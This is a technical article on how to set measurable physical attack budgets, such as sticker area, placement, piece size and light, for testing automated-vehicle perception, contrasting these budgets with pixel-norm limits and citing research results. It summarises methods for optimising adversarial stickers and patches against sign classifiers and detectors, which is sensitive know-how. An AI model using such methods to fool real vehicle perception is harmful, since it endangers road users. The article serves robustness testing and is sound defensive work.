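# Setting physical attack limits for testing vehicle perception

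## What a test of vehicle perception under attack has to specify

Automated vehicles, and many ordinary cars with driver assistance, perceive the road through cameras and often through lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Neural networks turn this data into a list of objects, each with a type and a position. An attacker can make this list wrong without touching the vehicle, for example by putting stickers on a sign or shining a light into a lens. Manufacturers and authorities therefore have reason to test perception against deliberate deception as well as against rain and dirt. Such a test needs a stated limit on what the attacker may do, because an attacker with no limit can always succeed, even by just hanging a sack over a stop sign.

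### From sensor to decision

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes perception as a pipeline. Sensors capture images and point clouds. Software filters, synchronises and calibrates the data, and sometimes fuses data from several sensors. Learned and rule-based algorithms then detect, classify, locate and track objects, and planning and control systems use the results.

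Most attacks in this literature target detection and classification. The network receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, and combines them through many layers whose weights come from training on labelled pictures. A classifier takes a picture of one object and outputs a score for each class it was trained on. A detector takes the whole scene and outputs boxes, each with a class and a score, and the software drops boxes that score below a threshold. Detectors are harder to fool because the attacker has to beat many overlapping boxes at different scales, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

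Small, well-chosen changes to the input can change the scores a lot. NIST's taxonomy defines an adversarial example as an input that stays similar to the original by some measure of distance but makes the model predict what the attacker wants. In the best-known physical case, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), the researchers computed a pattern of black and white patches, printed it and stuck it on a real stop sign 76 cm high. A classifier trained on 17 common US signs then read "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle that they tried in the lab, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) and up to 60° off axis. They also filmed while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away, and checked every tenth frame. The stickers worked in 84.8% of the frames checked, while the classifier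 read a clean sign correctly every time.

The researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand, so no detector had to find it, and they did not control the ambient light, which varied from indoor to outdoor. Both details matter for anyone adapting the set-up into a vehicle test.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A threat model describes the goal, knowledge and means of the attacker that a test assumes. Two goals recur in work on vehicles. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real object. Gupta and Passerone cite a printed patch on a car's bonnet that made the detector YOLOv3 miss the car. An appearing attack makes the system detect something that is not there. For example, a pedestrian shown on an electronic display can trigger emergency braking. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues have elements of both, since they make the system miss a stop sign and detect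 a speed limit sign instead.

An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs, or train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the same attack works on the original. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test the worst case. Eykholt and colleagues chose white-box access partly for that reason and partly because they expect an attacker to be able to reconstruct a close copy of a vehicle's model.

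A test has to specify the attacker's means in numbers. Here a *threat parameter* is a measurable physical quantity that a requirement limits, such as sticker area or laser power, and the *attack budget* is the full set of limits on what the attacker may do in the test. Machine-learning papers usually give the budget as a pixel norm, a single number for how much the image's pixel values changed, which testers cannot measure on a road sign. A success rate has no meaning without a threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the world, adds that success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or attack goals.

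A test also has to define success. The 84.8% above is a per-frame success rate, the share of single camera images in which the attack works. System-level success means that the vehicle as a whole does the wrong thing during an approach, and a per-frame rate alone can't establish whether the car runs the stop sign. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, illustrates the difference with a lidar attack that fakes a car ahead. Faking a car closer than 5 m, where the vehicle would brake at once, remains difficult against modern sensors. But a fake car at medium range that moves and persists over many frames can lead the prediction software to forecast a collision, which makes the planner brake hard. Tracking, which links detections from frame to frame, can also turn an attack that works in most frames into one that holds throughout.

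### A sentence that a test engineer can execute

The requirement "The perception system shall be robust to adversarial attacks" doesn't specify which attacks to test. One laboratory could pass a vehicle after putting a coin-sized sticker on a sign, and another could fail the same vehicle after covering the whole sign with a printed poster, without either making a mistake. NASA's checklist for writing requirements lists "robust" as an unverifiable term, along with "safe" and "adequate". Engineers using the checklist also check whether a means exists to measure compliance and whether anyone can state the criteria for verification.

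Here is a sentence that comes closer:

*With printed stickers covering at most 10% of the face of a 76 cm stop sign, the vehicle shall stop before the line in each of 30 approaches at 48 km/h, on dry asphalt, in daylight.*

The figures are placeholders. NASA's checklist allows a best estimate in such cases if it is marked "to be resolved" and has a rationale, a responsible person and a date. Even with placeholders, an engineer can measure sticker area with a ruler, set up the road, drive the 30 approaches and report pass or fail. It also helps that the gaps are easy to see. "Daylight" needs a range in lux, the speed needs a tolerance, and someone has to specify who designs the stickers and what they know about the model.

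The choice of 30 approaches also affects which failure rates the test is likely to reveal. If the runs are independent, a vehicle that fails one approach in ten has about a 4% chance of completing all 30 without a failure, and a vehicle that fails one in twenty has about a 21% chance. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that the verdict on a learned system can only be statistical, because such a system will always make some errors and engineers cannot trace each one to a faulty line of code and fix it. The requirement should therefore specify from the start the number of runs and how many failures it tolerates.

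In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST (2026) built something close to an executable test. They simulate a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) and run five detectors on the camera view. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f), where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient of the road. With a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is 25.84 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). For the dry-road test they fix the distance at 25.55 m. Perception passes if the detectors' mean score for "stop sign" reaches 0.75 before the car is that close and stays at or above 0.75 afterwards.

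In clear weather, a clean sign passes, but a sign with altered contrast, texture and colour fails, with a mean score of about 0.40 at the stopping distance against a threshold of 0.75. The researchers stress that this threshold is specific to the scenario. The score is an average over five detectors and doesn't measure any actual vehicle's behaviour, but it does allow a definite pass or fail at a specified distance from the sign.

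The test lacks an attack budget. Vassilev and colleagues give the weather in numbers, with fog density and rain as percentages of the simulator's scale and the sun's height in degrees. They describe the attacks mostly in words, such as spray paint "tactically applied" or an ambulance parked to cause "moderate" occlusion. Anyone with their published code can rerun the simulation, but a tester painting a real sign could not tell from the description how much paint to use.

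### Limits, conditions and consequences

Vassilev and colleagues list weather and attack separately, which is the right start because the test involves different kinds of quantities, and a requirement has to treat each kind differently.

The attacker chooses some quantities, such as the area, position and material of a sticker, or the power, wavelength and duration of a light beam. Others, such as viewing distance, daylight and speed, describe conditions in which the vehicle has to work whether or not anyone attacks it. These come from the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light for which the manufacturer designed the driving function. Regulators now explicitly ask for a description of this domain. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving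 in June 2026. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says a manufacturer must describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. It describes the draft's general performance requirements as qualitative, so a tester who wants a number for sticker area or laser power will probably have to derive it elsewhere.

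Other quantities follow from the attack and the conditions together, so nobody chooses them. The main one is the number of changed pixels. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A square sticker 10 cm wide, seen head-on, spans 10 pixels at 10 m and 4 pixels at 25 m, so it covers about 100 pixels in one image and 16 in the other. If the camera had twice the resolution in each direction, the same sticker at 25 m would cover 64. The attack is the same in all three cases. A limit on changed pixels would therefore constrain the viewing distance and the choice of camera as well as the attacker, and the same sticker would count as a bigger attack on a better camera. Testers should record such numbers because they help to explain results, but the requirement should not limit them.

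The test must set a maximum for each quantity the attacker controls, such as the share of a sign that a sticker can cover. It doesn't need a minimum, because the attacker can always do less. Any sticker allowed under a 5% limit is also allowed under a 10% limit, so a vehicle that withstands the worst pattern at 10% also withstands the smaller ones. The tester has to search hard for that worst pattern, because a weak search makes any vehicle look good.

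Passing under one operating condition does not guarantee passing under another, so a requirement has to specify a range of conditions, and the test has to cover it. Passing at 10 m is no evidence about 30 m, and the worst distance may not be at either end of the range. As the simulated car of Vassilev and colleagues approached the altered sign, the mean score stayed near 0.65 from about 44 m to 35 m, dropped to about 0.15 at 32 m, and rose to 0.40 at 25.55 m. A test at three well-spaced distances could easily have missed the dip. The range also has to extend far enough to show whether the car would see the sign in time to stop. All the lab positions that Eykholt and colleagues used are within 12 m of the sign, less than half the dry stopping distance from 30 mph, so only their drive-by footage is relevant to that question for a car at that speed.

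How the test spreads its samples over the range also changes the result. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, and one with the proportions reversed measures 86%. A per-frame success rate depends in the same way on the mix of near and far frames. Wiesbrock proposes sampling conditions in proportion to how often they occur in the operational design domain. That seems right for natural failures but fits attacks less well, because an attacker who cannot change the weather can still wait for a low sun and pick the road. A test under attack should therefore report the result for the worst part of the range alongside the average.

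### Optimising over many views

The maximum and the range also depend on each other because of how attackers design their patterns. A pattern computed for one image usually stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) solved this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker picks a distribution of views (distances, rotations, lighting, camera noise), simulates a new batch at each step, and adjusts the pattern to raise the average score of the wrong class over the batch, with a penalty for how visible the change is. In symbols, the pattern x′ maximises E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ·E[d(t(x′), t(x))], where x is the original, y the wrong class, t a randomly drawn view, d a measure of visible difference and λ the weight of the visibility penalty. They used this method to 3D-print a turtle that a standard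 classifier classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, and as a turtle in only 2.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also describes this method as a basis for attacks on road signs. Eykholt and colleagues used a variant that mixes simulated views with real photographs of signs, reasoning that simulation alone can miss physical effects.

Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider set of views generally requires a larger change to the object. A 10% sticker limit is therefore a different test when the attack must work head-on from 10 to 15 m than when it must work from 10 to 60 m and at every angle the road allows. The tester should fix the range of conditions first and let the sticker designer optimise over exactly that range. Otherwise the vehicle may pass only because the pattern was made for a different view.

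## Why pixel-norm budgets do not describe physical attacks

Machine-learning papers usually limit a pixel norm rather than sticker area, so most of the existing attacks, benchmarks and hardened models an engineer finds will be based on pixel-norm limits. A pixel-norm limit covers quite different changes to an image than a sticker limit does.

### The norms and the usual requirement

An image can be represented as a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled from 0 to 1. An attack changes x to x + δ, and the Lp norm of the change is ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) lists three versions as the main ones in use. L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞, the limit for very large p, is the largest change to any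 single number. L0 counts the changed pixels, however much each one changed.

The usual requirement is then

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, y the right answer and ε the budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this rule, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker gets an image drawn at random from the data and may alter it within the budget.

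*Off the Rails* (2026), which attacks the planning software of automated vehicles, still uses an L∞ budget of 8/255, so each pixel value can change by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates which direction to move each pixel value in the front camera's image to harm the plan, moves it by 2/255, cuts any total change beyond 8/255 back to that limit, and repeats this 20 times.

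### One sticker in three norms

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 76 cm sign about 12 m away fills an image of 64 by 64 pixels. For simplicity, this example treats the sign as square and pure red, or (1, 0, 0) in red, green and blue. The attacker covers 5% of it with a plain white sticker, (1, 1, 1), about 17 cm wide.

The sticker covers about 205 of the 4,096 pixels. The red channel stays at 1, while green and blue go from 0 to 1, so about 410 numbers change by the full range. The L2 norm is √410, or about 20, and the L∞ norm is 1.

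An L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, allows each of the 12,288 numbers in the image to change by up to that amount. If they all change by the full amount, the L2 norm is 0.031 × √12,288, or about 3.5. This faint pattern changes twenty times as many pixels as the sticker, but its L2 norm is about a sixth of the sticker's.

At 24 m, the sign spans 32 by 32 pixels and the sticker covers about 51 of them, a quarter as many as at 12 m. The L2 norm is half as large, although the sticker has not changed. Halving the exposure at 12 m also halves the norm, if pixel values are proportional to light.

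| Change to the image | Pixels changed (L0) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White sticker on 5% of the sign, 12 m | 205 | 20 | 1 |
| Same sticker, 24 m | 51 | 10 | 1 |
| Same sticker, 12 m, half the exposure | 205 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Faint pattern using all of an 8/255 budget, 12 m | 4,096 | 3.5 | 0.031 |

### The norm depends on the camera

A limit of L2 ≤ 15 would forbid this sticker at 12 m and allow it at 24 m, because the norm compares the camera's output pixel values, which also depend on the lens, exposure control and software.

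The number of pixels a sticker changes also depends on the network's input size. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, a study for the German Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested two traffic-sign classifiers on photographs between 25 and 266 pixels high. They scaled every photograph to 32 by 32 pixels for one network and to 299 by 299 for the other. If a sign fills the photograph, a sticker covering 5% of it takes up about 51 input pixels for the first network and about 4,470 for the second.

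Dividing L0 by the number of pixels on the sign would remove most of this dependence. The result is roughly the ratio of the patch area to the area of the sign face, which a tester can measure on the sign with a ruler. An L0 limit also allows 205 separate dots scattered over the sign, which is a different attack from one sticker.

### Allowed but impossible, easy but forbidden

Under an L∞ budget, each pixel value can move up or down independently and the pattern can change every frame, which no printer or lamp can achieve. One pixel covers about 1.2 cm of the sign at 12 m and about 2.4 cm at 24 m, so if a print has a separate shade for each pixel at 12 m, the camera averages those shades together from further away. A lamp can only add light, so it cannot darken a pixel. The attack in *Off the Rails* can alter the whole front camera image, including any sky, before the software stitches the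 camera views together. This requires access to the data inside the vehicle, and an attacker with that access has little reason to keep pixel changes within 8/255.

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a study from the European Commission's research centre, Hamon and Junklewitz write a physical attack as M · δ, where δ is the change to the image and the mask M is 1 for pixels the attacker can reach and 0 for all others. The mask describes where the change is, but a norm limit on the size of the change would still exclude ordinary stickers. A white sticker on a red sign produces a change with an L∞ norm of 1, so only a budget of 1 allows it, and that budget allows every possible image, including one without a sign.

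An L2 budget of 20 also allows a change of about 46/255 to every number in the image. A budget large enough for the sticker allows the same uniform change at any resolution, because the L2 norms of the sticker and of a uniform change both grow with the square root of the pixel count. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tried to train stop-sign classifiers to withstand L∞ changes of 32/255, but the resulting models got more than 90% of unaltered images wrong. So, at least with that training method, a budget big enough for the sticker is too big for a usable classifier.

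### Invisibility as a hidden assumption

The limit is small because the norm is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses ε to trade off attack success against visual quality. Its default ε is a compromise, since larger values make the image visibly worse and improve the attack little.

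Norms are a poor guide to what people notice. Sharif and colleagues give examples of 32 by 32 photographs that look much the same after a slight rotation or shift but differ in at least 3,010 of 3,072 pixel values. The L2 norm of the difference is at least 15.8, compared with only 10 for the white sticker at this resolution. Changing a small share of the pixels can also alter what people see. When Sharif and colleagues deliberately changed about 4% of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, people named the right digit only about 3% of the time. More elaborate measures of image similarity may not help much. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), another study with human participants, also warns against three of them.

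Gilmer and colleagues argue, more basically, that attackers on the road may not need invisible changes. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make indistinguishable changes and found no compelling case. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can scratch it, cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. They accept that subtlety has some value, since a subtle attack can last longer and is easier to deny, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one.

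This argument also weakens the case for sticker tests. If knocking the sign over is always easier, there seems to be little reason to limit the attacker to 10% of its face. One possible answer is that a missing sign misleads human drivers too, and designers already have to handle missing signs because wind blows them over. Stickers that leave the sign readable to people mislead only the machine. That seems a good reason to test stickers separately, but it doesn't determine the percentage. That has to come from what attackers can do and what they need to preserve (Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers partly by this), and pixel values contain no information about either.

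### The case for norms

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, had helped introduce the norm rule as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder ones. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, call the rule simple and well-posed but reject it as a model of real attacks. A norm test needs no sign, camera or track, and another laboratory can repeat it with exactly the same images and ε.

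A pixel-norm budget also allows mathematical proof, which no number of track runs can provide. A verification tool calculates bounds on each network layer's output that cover every input within the budget. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case they allow, the requirement holds for that image. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the tool can split the problem into smaller parts and try again.

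*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 such tools. The organisers ran them on cloud hardware of equal cost, awarded 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and deducted 150 for each wrong answer. One benchmark has 45 problems on three traffic-sign classifiers. The previous contest's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), lists L∞ budgets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 for this benchmark, evidently in brightness steps. According to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), only four of the seven tools in the 2023 contest produced results on these problems.

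Repeatability takes some work even here. In earlier contests, the organisers accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could in principle both count as correct. They now check the input limits exactly and fix the version of the software that runs the network. The remaining disputes concern differences of at most 0.0001 in a network's output, and tests with a real sign in daylight will not reach that precision.

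However, Berghoff and colleagues wrote in 2021 that proof methods did not extend to the large networks used in practice and mostly covered norm-bounded pixel changes. The 2026 benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the traffic-sign networks have only 0.9 to 1.7 million and use a simplified design that reduces weights or internal signals to +1 and −1. These networks only classify signs, so a proof about them doesn't cover the detector that has to find the sign first.

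Without a proof of robustness, researchers have to estimate it by attacking the model, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that turned out weaker than first reported once others attacked them properly. They also note that calculating norm robustness exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. Two attack-based scores at the same ε are therefore less comparable than they look.

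### What a norm result implies about stickers

Suppose a tool proves that a classifier reads one image of a stop sign correctly as long as no recorded value changes by more than 8/255. The proof covers any physical or digital attack on that image that stays within this limit, which might include a faint stain. It doesn't cover the white sticker, which exceeds the limit by a factor of 32, or the same sign photographed from another distance. A failed norm test is also weak evidence that a sticker would fool the classifier, because the pattern that caused the failure may be impossible to print.

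Wu and colleagues tested whether models hardened against norm attacks also resist stickers better, using 40 images of stop signs to which they digitally added stickers in the style of Eykholt and colleagues. Most of the models trained against L∞ attacks did at best slightly better than an ordinary one, and the best of them stayed below 50% accuracy against the stronger sticker attacks. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, reached slightly above 60%. The hardened models did much better against the norm attacks they had trained on, so the training had worked, but much of the benefit did not carry over to stickers.

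The two classifiers of Berghoff and colleagues show the mismatch even more clearly. The scores are the share of initially correctly classified images for which the testers found no change within the limits that caused an error.

| Type of change | Smaller network, trained from scratch | Larger network, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| L0 | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| One sticker on the sign | 33.8% | 27.2% |

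The smaller network is much more robust than the larger one under L∞, but less robust under L0. Against stickers, both perform similarly and poorly. Two models are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that a norm score can't replace a sticker test.

Some researchers treat pixel-norm attacks and physical attacks separately. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) evaluates an 8/255 budget and sticker attacks as separate threat models. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues use a norm budget of 0.3 in a trial audit but add that testing against physical attacks is more important. Wu and colleagues replace the norm with a rectangle of fixed size that the attacker can place anywhere in the image and fill with any pattern. Models trained against such rectangles resisted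 their sticker attack far better. But the rectangle's size is set in pixels, so the physical size it corresponds to changes with distance.

### Limiting actions instead of pixels

Liu and colleagues treat the image as a function of lighting and object shape, and limit how much these can change instead of limiting the pixel values directly. Their rendering software calculates how each pixel responds to a small change in the lighting. An attacker can combine this with how the classifier's error responds to each pixel to work out which way to change the lighting.

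A vehicle test can use the same idea with quantities that an engineer can measure. Let the image be

x = g(s, a, c),

where s is the scene (the sign, the road and the surroundings), a is what the attacker does and c is the viewing condition. The function g stands for everything between the scene and the network's input: light, lens, exposure and image processing. The requirement becomes

F(g(s, a, c)) is correct for every a in A and every c in C.

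F is the function under test, such as sign detection. When success is measured at the system level, F is the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and c describes an entire approach, including speed. The requirement must also specify the scenes, such as which signs and backgrounds to include.

The set A is the attack budget and, unlike a norm budget, it stays the same when the camera changes. For stickers, each element a specifies shape, position, material and printed pattern, and A might contain every combination with an area ratio of at most 10%. For light, a specifies the emitter's power, wavelength, duration and position. The set C contains the distances, angles, illuminance levels (visible light per unit area, in lux) and weather that the operational design domain specifies.

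The pixel change is now a by-product of the attacker's action a. It equals g(s, a, c) − g(s, a₀, c), where a₀ means the attacker does nothing.

A tester can cover C reasonably well but can only search A. C has a handful of dimensions. Ten distances, five angles and four light levels make 200 combinations, and the tester can add more where results change quickly. In A, a single sticker divided into 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰, even with its position and colours fixed. So the tester runs an optimiser to look for patterns that cause failures. One confirmed failure disproves the requirement, but a search that finds none doesn't prove it, because another method or more effort might still find one. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 18 failed defences had looked strong because standard optimisers had trouble finding their errors.

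A test report therefore has to specify the search method, the attacker's access to the model and the number of attempts. An attacker with more freedom should never do worse, so Gilmer and colleagues also suggest checking for cases where one does, which they call hardness inversion. If stickers covering 10% of a sign fool the system less often than stickers covering 5%, the search at 10% was too weak.

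Many testers paste stickers into photographs digitally instead of photographing real ones. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* treats the resulting accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy against real stickers, because printing errors and camera noise would weaken a real sticker. This is plausible for a given pattern, but if the digital search missed the most effective pattern, a real attacker may find a more effective one than the search did. Rendering can also be inaccurate. The software of Liu and colleagues assumes matte surfaces and distant light sources, which poorly suits a reflective road sign in a car's headlights.

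Formal proof can still be possible without pixel norms. In one benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, a generator network produces camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one of which sets the distance. Verification tools analyse this generator joined to a second network that takes the images as input, so they can prove a property for a range of distances at once. The proof applies to the generator's images, and someone still has to show that a real camera would record the same thing.

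## Patches and stickers: area, placement and material

An attacker who prints stickers chooses their size, number, shape, colour, material and placement. Each choice is a possible threat parameter, so a requirement needs a way to measure it and a reason for its maximum. Researchers report area, the obvious parameter to start with, in several incompatible ways.

### One sticker, three percentages

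A regular octagon that measures w between opposite sides has an area of 2(√2 − 1)w², or about 0.83w². A stop sign 75 cm across therefore has a face of about 0.47 m². A 10 cm square sticker has an area of 0.01 m², so it covers about 2.1% of the face.

The sticker covers 1.8% of the sign's bounding box, the rectangle that a detector draws around the sign. This box is 75 cm square, or 0.56 m². The sticker's share of the whole image is much smaller and changes with distance. The table assumes a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

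| Distance | Share of sign face | Share of bounding box | Share of whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.12% |
| 10 m | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| 25 m | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.0008% |

Only the patch's share of the sign face describes what the attacker did to the sign. Its share of the bounding box stays constant as the car approaches but depends on the sign's shape. An octagon fills 83% of its box and an upright triangle only 50%, so a limit of 5% of the box allows a patch to cover 6% of a stop sign or 10% of a triangular warning sign. The patch's share of the image changes with both distance and the lens, so it has the same problem as a pixel norm.

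The tester can find the area of an irregular sticker by comparing its weight with that of a square of known size cut from the same sheet. The requirement also has to give the sign's size, because 10% of the face is equal to a 17 cm square on a 60 cm stop sign and a 26 cm square on a 90 cm one.

### What mere covering does

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, put printed patches on a stop sign in front of a small research car. They used an image generator to make three patterns from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear, designed to look natural while lowering the detector's score for "stop". They printed each pattern in three sizes, tried it at three positions on the sign, and measured from five distances between 0.30 and 0.90 m. In each test, the car and the sign stood still for 15 seconds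 while the car's detector scored every frame. They repeated the tests with plain white and black squares.

The patch sizes are reported as shares of the image at 0.30 m: 6.3%, 10.7% and 14.2%. A patch's share of the image falls roughly with the square of the distance, so at 0.60 m the large patch covers about 3.6% of the image, less than the small patch at 0.30 m. But the large black square at 0.60 m lowered the score by 0.146, while the small black square at 0.30 m did not lower it. The share of the sign that a patch covers seems to matter more here, and calculating it from these percentages also requires the sign's own share of the image.

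The table shows the change in the mean score, averaged over the three positions. Without a patch, the score was between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the distance.

| Size and distance | White square | Black square | Three optimised patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.30 m | +0.022 | +0.001 | −0.128 to −0.223 |
| Medium, 0.30 m | −0.197 | −0.199 | −0.279 to −0.342 |
| Large, 0.30 m | −0.270 | −0.232 | −0.323 to −0.359 |
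| Large, 0.60 m | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.041 to −0.106 |
| Large, 0.90 m | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.004 to −0.013 |

At 0.30 m, the best large pattern lowered the score by 0.359, but a plain white square of the same size achieved three quarters of that. The black square lowered the score more than all three patterns at 0.60 m, and the white square did so at 0.90 m. The small patches are the best evidence that the patterns themselves have an effect. At 0.30 m, the best small pattern lowered the score by 0.22 more than the better plain square, compared with 0.14 more for medium patches and 0.09 more for large ones. Some patches raised the score by about 0.02, so differences of that size probably mean little.

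D'Urso and colleagues conclude that tests of physical patches need an occlusion baseline, and their numbers support this well. The plain patch should have the same size, shape, position and material as the optimised one. The tester should use at least a black patch and a white one, since neither colour was consistently stronger. A vehicle that fails with a plain patch may well also fail with mud or snow on the sign, a problem that has little to do with deception. If the vehicle passes with the plain patches and fails with the optimised one, the pattern is the likely cause.

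The baseline can also help set the maximum area. As a patch grows, more of its effect comes from covering the sign, until even a plain patch hides it. One reasonable maximum is the largest plain patch under which a vehicle must still recognise the sign. The requirement should set this size in advance for all vehicles. If each manufacturer derived it from its own car, a car that fails under a small plain patch would face an easier attack test. The attacker's effort and the reactions of passers-by may justify a lower limit, but neither can be derived from the geometry.

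### Pieces, shape and position

Sticker tests on road signs go back largely to Eykholt and colleagues, who tried several designs, including black and white "art" stickers. They printed a poster of a stop sign with a faint pattern over its whole face, and their first classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 lab positions and in every frame they checked from a moving car. Stickers that looked like graffiti, with the words "LOVE" and "HATE", worked at 10 of the 15 positions, and all five failures were within 10 feet (3 m) of the sign. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, a new set of art stickers worked at 12 of 15 positions and in 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

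These rates reflect the two classifiers more than stickers in general. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained both network designs on both the US and the German sign data and compared them with five general-purpose networks. The two older designs, which many later papers still use as targets, were generally easier to fool. The training data also mattered. When they moved a camera towards printed signs with inconspicuous patterns, the attack on the smaller design succeeded 100% of the time if it was trained on US signs and 1.7% if it was trained on German ones. A sticker limit based on the 2017 success rates would therefore be a poor guide to a current vehicle.

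Eykholt and colleagues used a mask to confine the pattern to part of the sign, but set no maximum area. They found the best place for the pattern in two steps. They first let it cover the whole face but penalised the sum of all changes, which favours changes concentrated where they have the most effect. They then shaped the stickers to cover those places and recomputed the pattern. A tester who fixes the position in advance prevents the attacker from choosing it. Averaging over three positions, as D'Urso and colleagues did, hides the result at the worst position.

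Testers can easily measure a sticker's position as the distance in centimetres from the centre of the sign to the centre of the sticker, plus a rotation in degrees. The limit on position is a region of the sign that stickers must stay within. The simplest choice is the whole face, and the main reason to allow less is to keep the sign readable for people. In that case, the tester can cut a template that leaves the lettering free and reject any sticker that extends beyond it.

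The number of pieces needs its own limit because a limit on area doesn't restrict how the attacker spreads the material. Ten per cent of the area of a 75 cm stop sign is one square 21.6 cm wide or a hundred squares 2.2 cm wide. At 25 m, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records each small square as less than one pixel and blends it with the red around it. From close up, a hundred pieces let the attacker change the sign almost everywhere. The time needed to apply them by the roadside doesn't set a maximum, because sign makers use transfer film to apply many cut pieces at once. A minimum width for each piece, which a tester can check with callipers, is probably a better limit than a count. It also rules out long, very thin shapes that have almost no area.

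#### Stickers confined to the edge

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, restricted both the shape and position of their patch. It is a thin ring along the edge of the sign, which leaves the symbols in the middle uncovered so that drivers are less likely to notice the patch. The ring's width is 4% of the shorter side of the input image, and it covers less than 10% of the image on average.

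That percentage of the image can be a much larger share of the sign. If a 75 cm stop sign spans three quarters of the width of a square image, the image covers one square metre at the sign's distance and the ring is 4 cm wide. A ring of that width lying entirely inside the sign's edge covers 9.4% of the image but 20% of the sign face. A requirement limiting the ring to 10% of the sign face would exclude it and allow a ring at most about 1.9 cm wide.

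When the attacker knew the model, confining the attack to a ring at the image's edge reduced its success less than one might expect. In digital tests on four classifiers, the best success rates were between 80% and 92%. On one of these networks, the ring did about as well as an attack that could change the whole image, and better than a square patch of 24 by 24 pixels. However, the square covered only 3.5% of the 128 by 128 image, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from that of area. Ji and colleagues also tried rings of 2% and 6% and found that wider ones worked better. An attacker who keeps to the edge seems to need more material, though a fair test would compare a ring and a central patch of equal area.

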